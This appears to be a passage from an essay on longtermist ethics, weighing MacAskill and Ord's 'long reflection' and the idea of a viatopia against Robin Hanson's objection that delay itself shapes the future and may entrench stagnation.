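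A society in viatopia may also struggle to decide when it has reflected enough. Forethought doubts that reflection would lead most people to the same view, even with help from machines much smarter than us. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experience is best, and so about what to fill the galaxies with. If Forethought is right, more time might make people's disagreements better informed without resolving them, and people would have to go back to trading.

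A more basic objection is that waiting also shapes the future. MacAskill and Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Estimates of how long this might take have ranged from centuries to millions of years. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Hanson (2021) calls the proposal a mistake. He argues, in passages excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that many small choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse, and that only something like a world government could prevent such changes for centuries. In his view, people would grow used to a society that did nothing but discuss, and might come to think it ideal. The reflection might last forever if a small group could veto any proposal to end it.

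One commenter in that discussion suggests that a civilisation could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another answers that, with unlimited resources, almost nothing short of extinction is truly irreversible, so the rule would forbid very little. MacAskill replies that a viatopia needn't involve a long reflection, and that with much better technology people might do their thinking quickly. That avoids the centuries of stagnation, but part of the problem remains because his conditions for a viatopia include institutions that are hard to overturn. Whoever designs those institutions will decide who takes part in later decisions and what counts as a better argument.

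If a civilisation leaves a rainforest standing, it can still build digital minds there later, but it may never be able to restore a rainforest it has cleared. People who value nature therefore have more to gain from delay. But for anyone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives, each year of delay means another year of those lives, which nothing learned later can undo.
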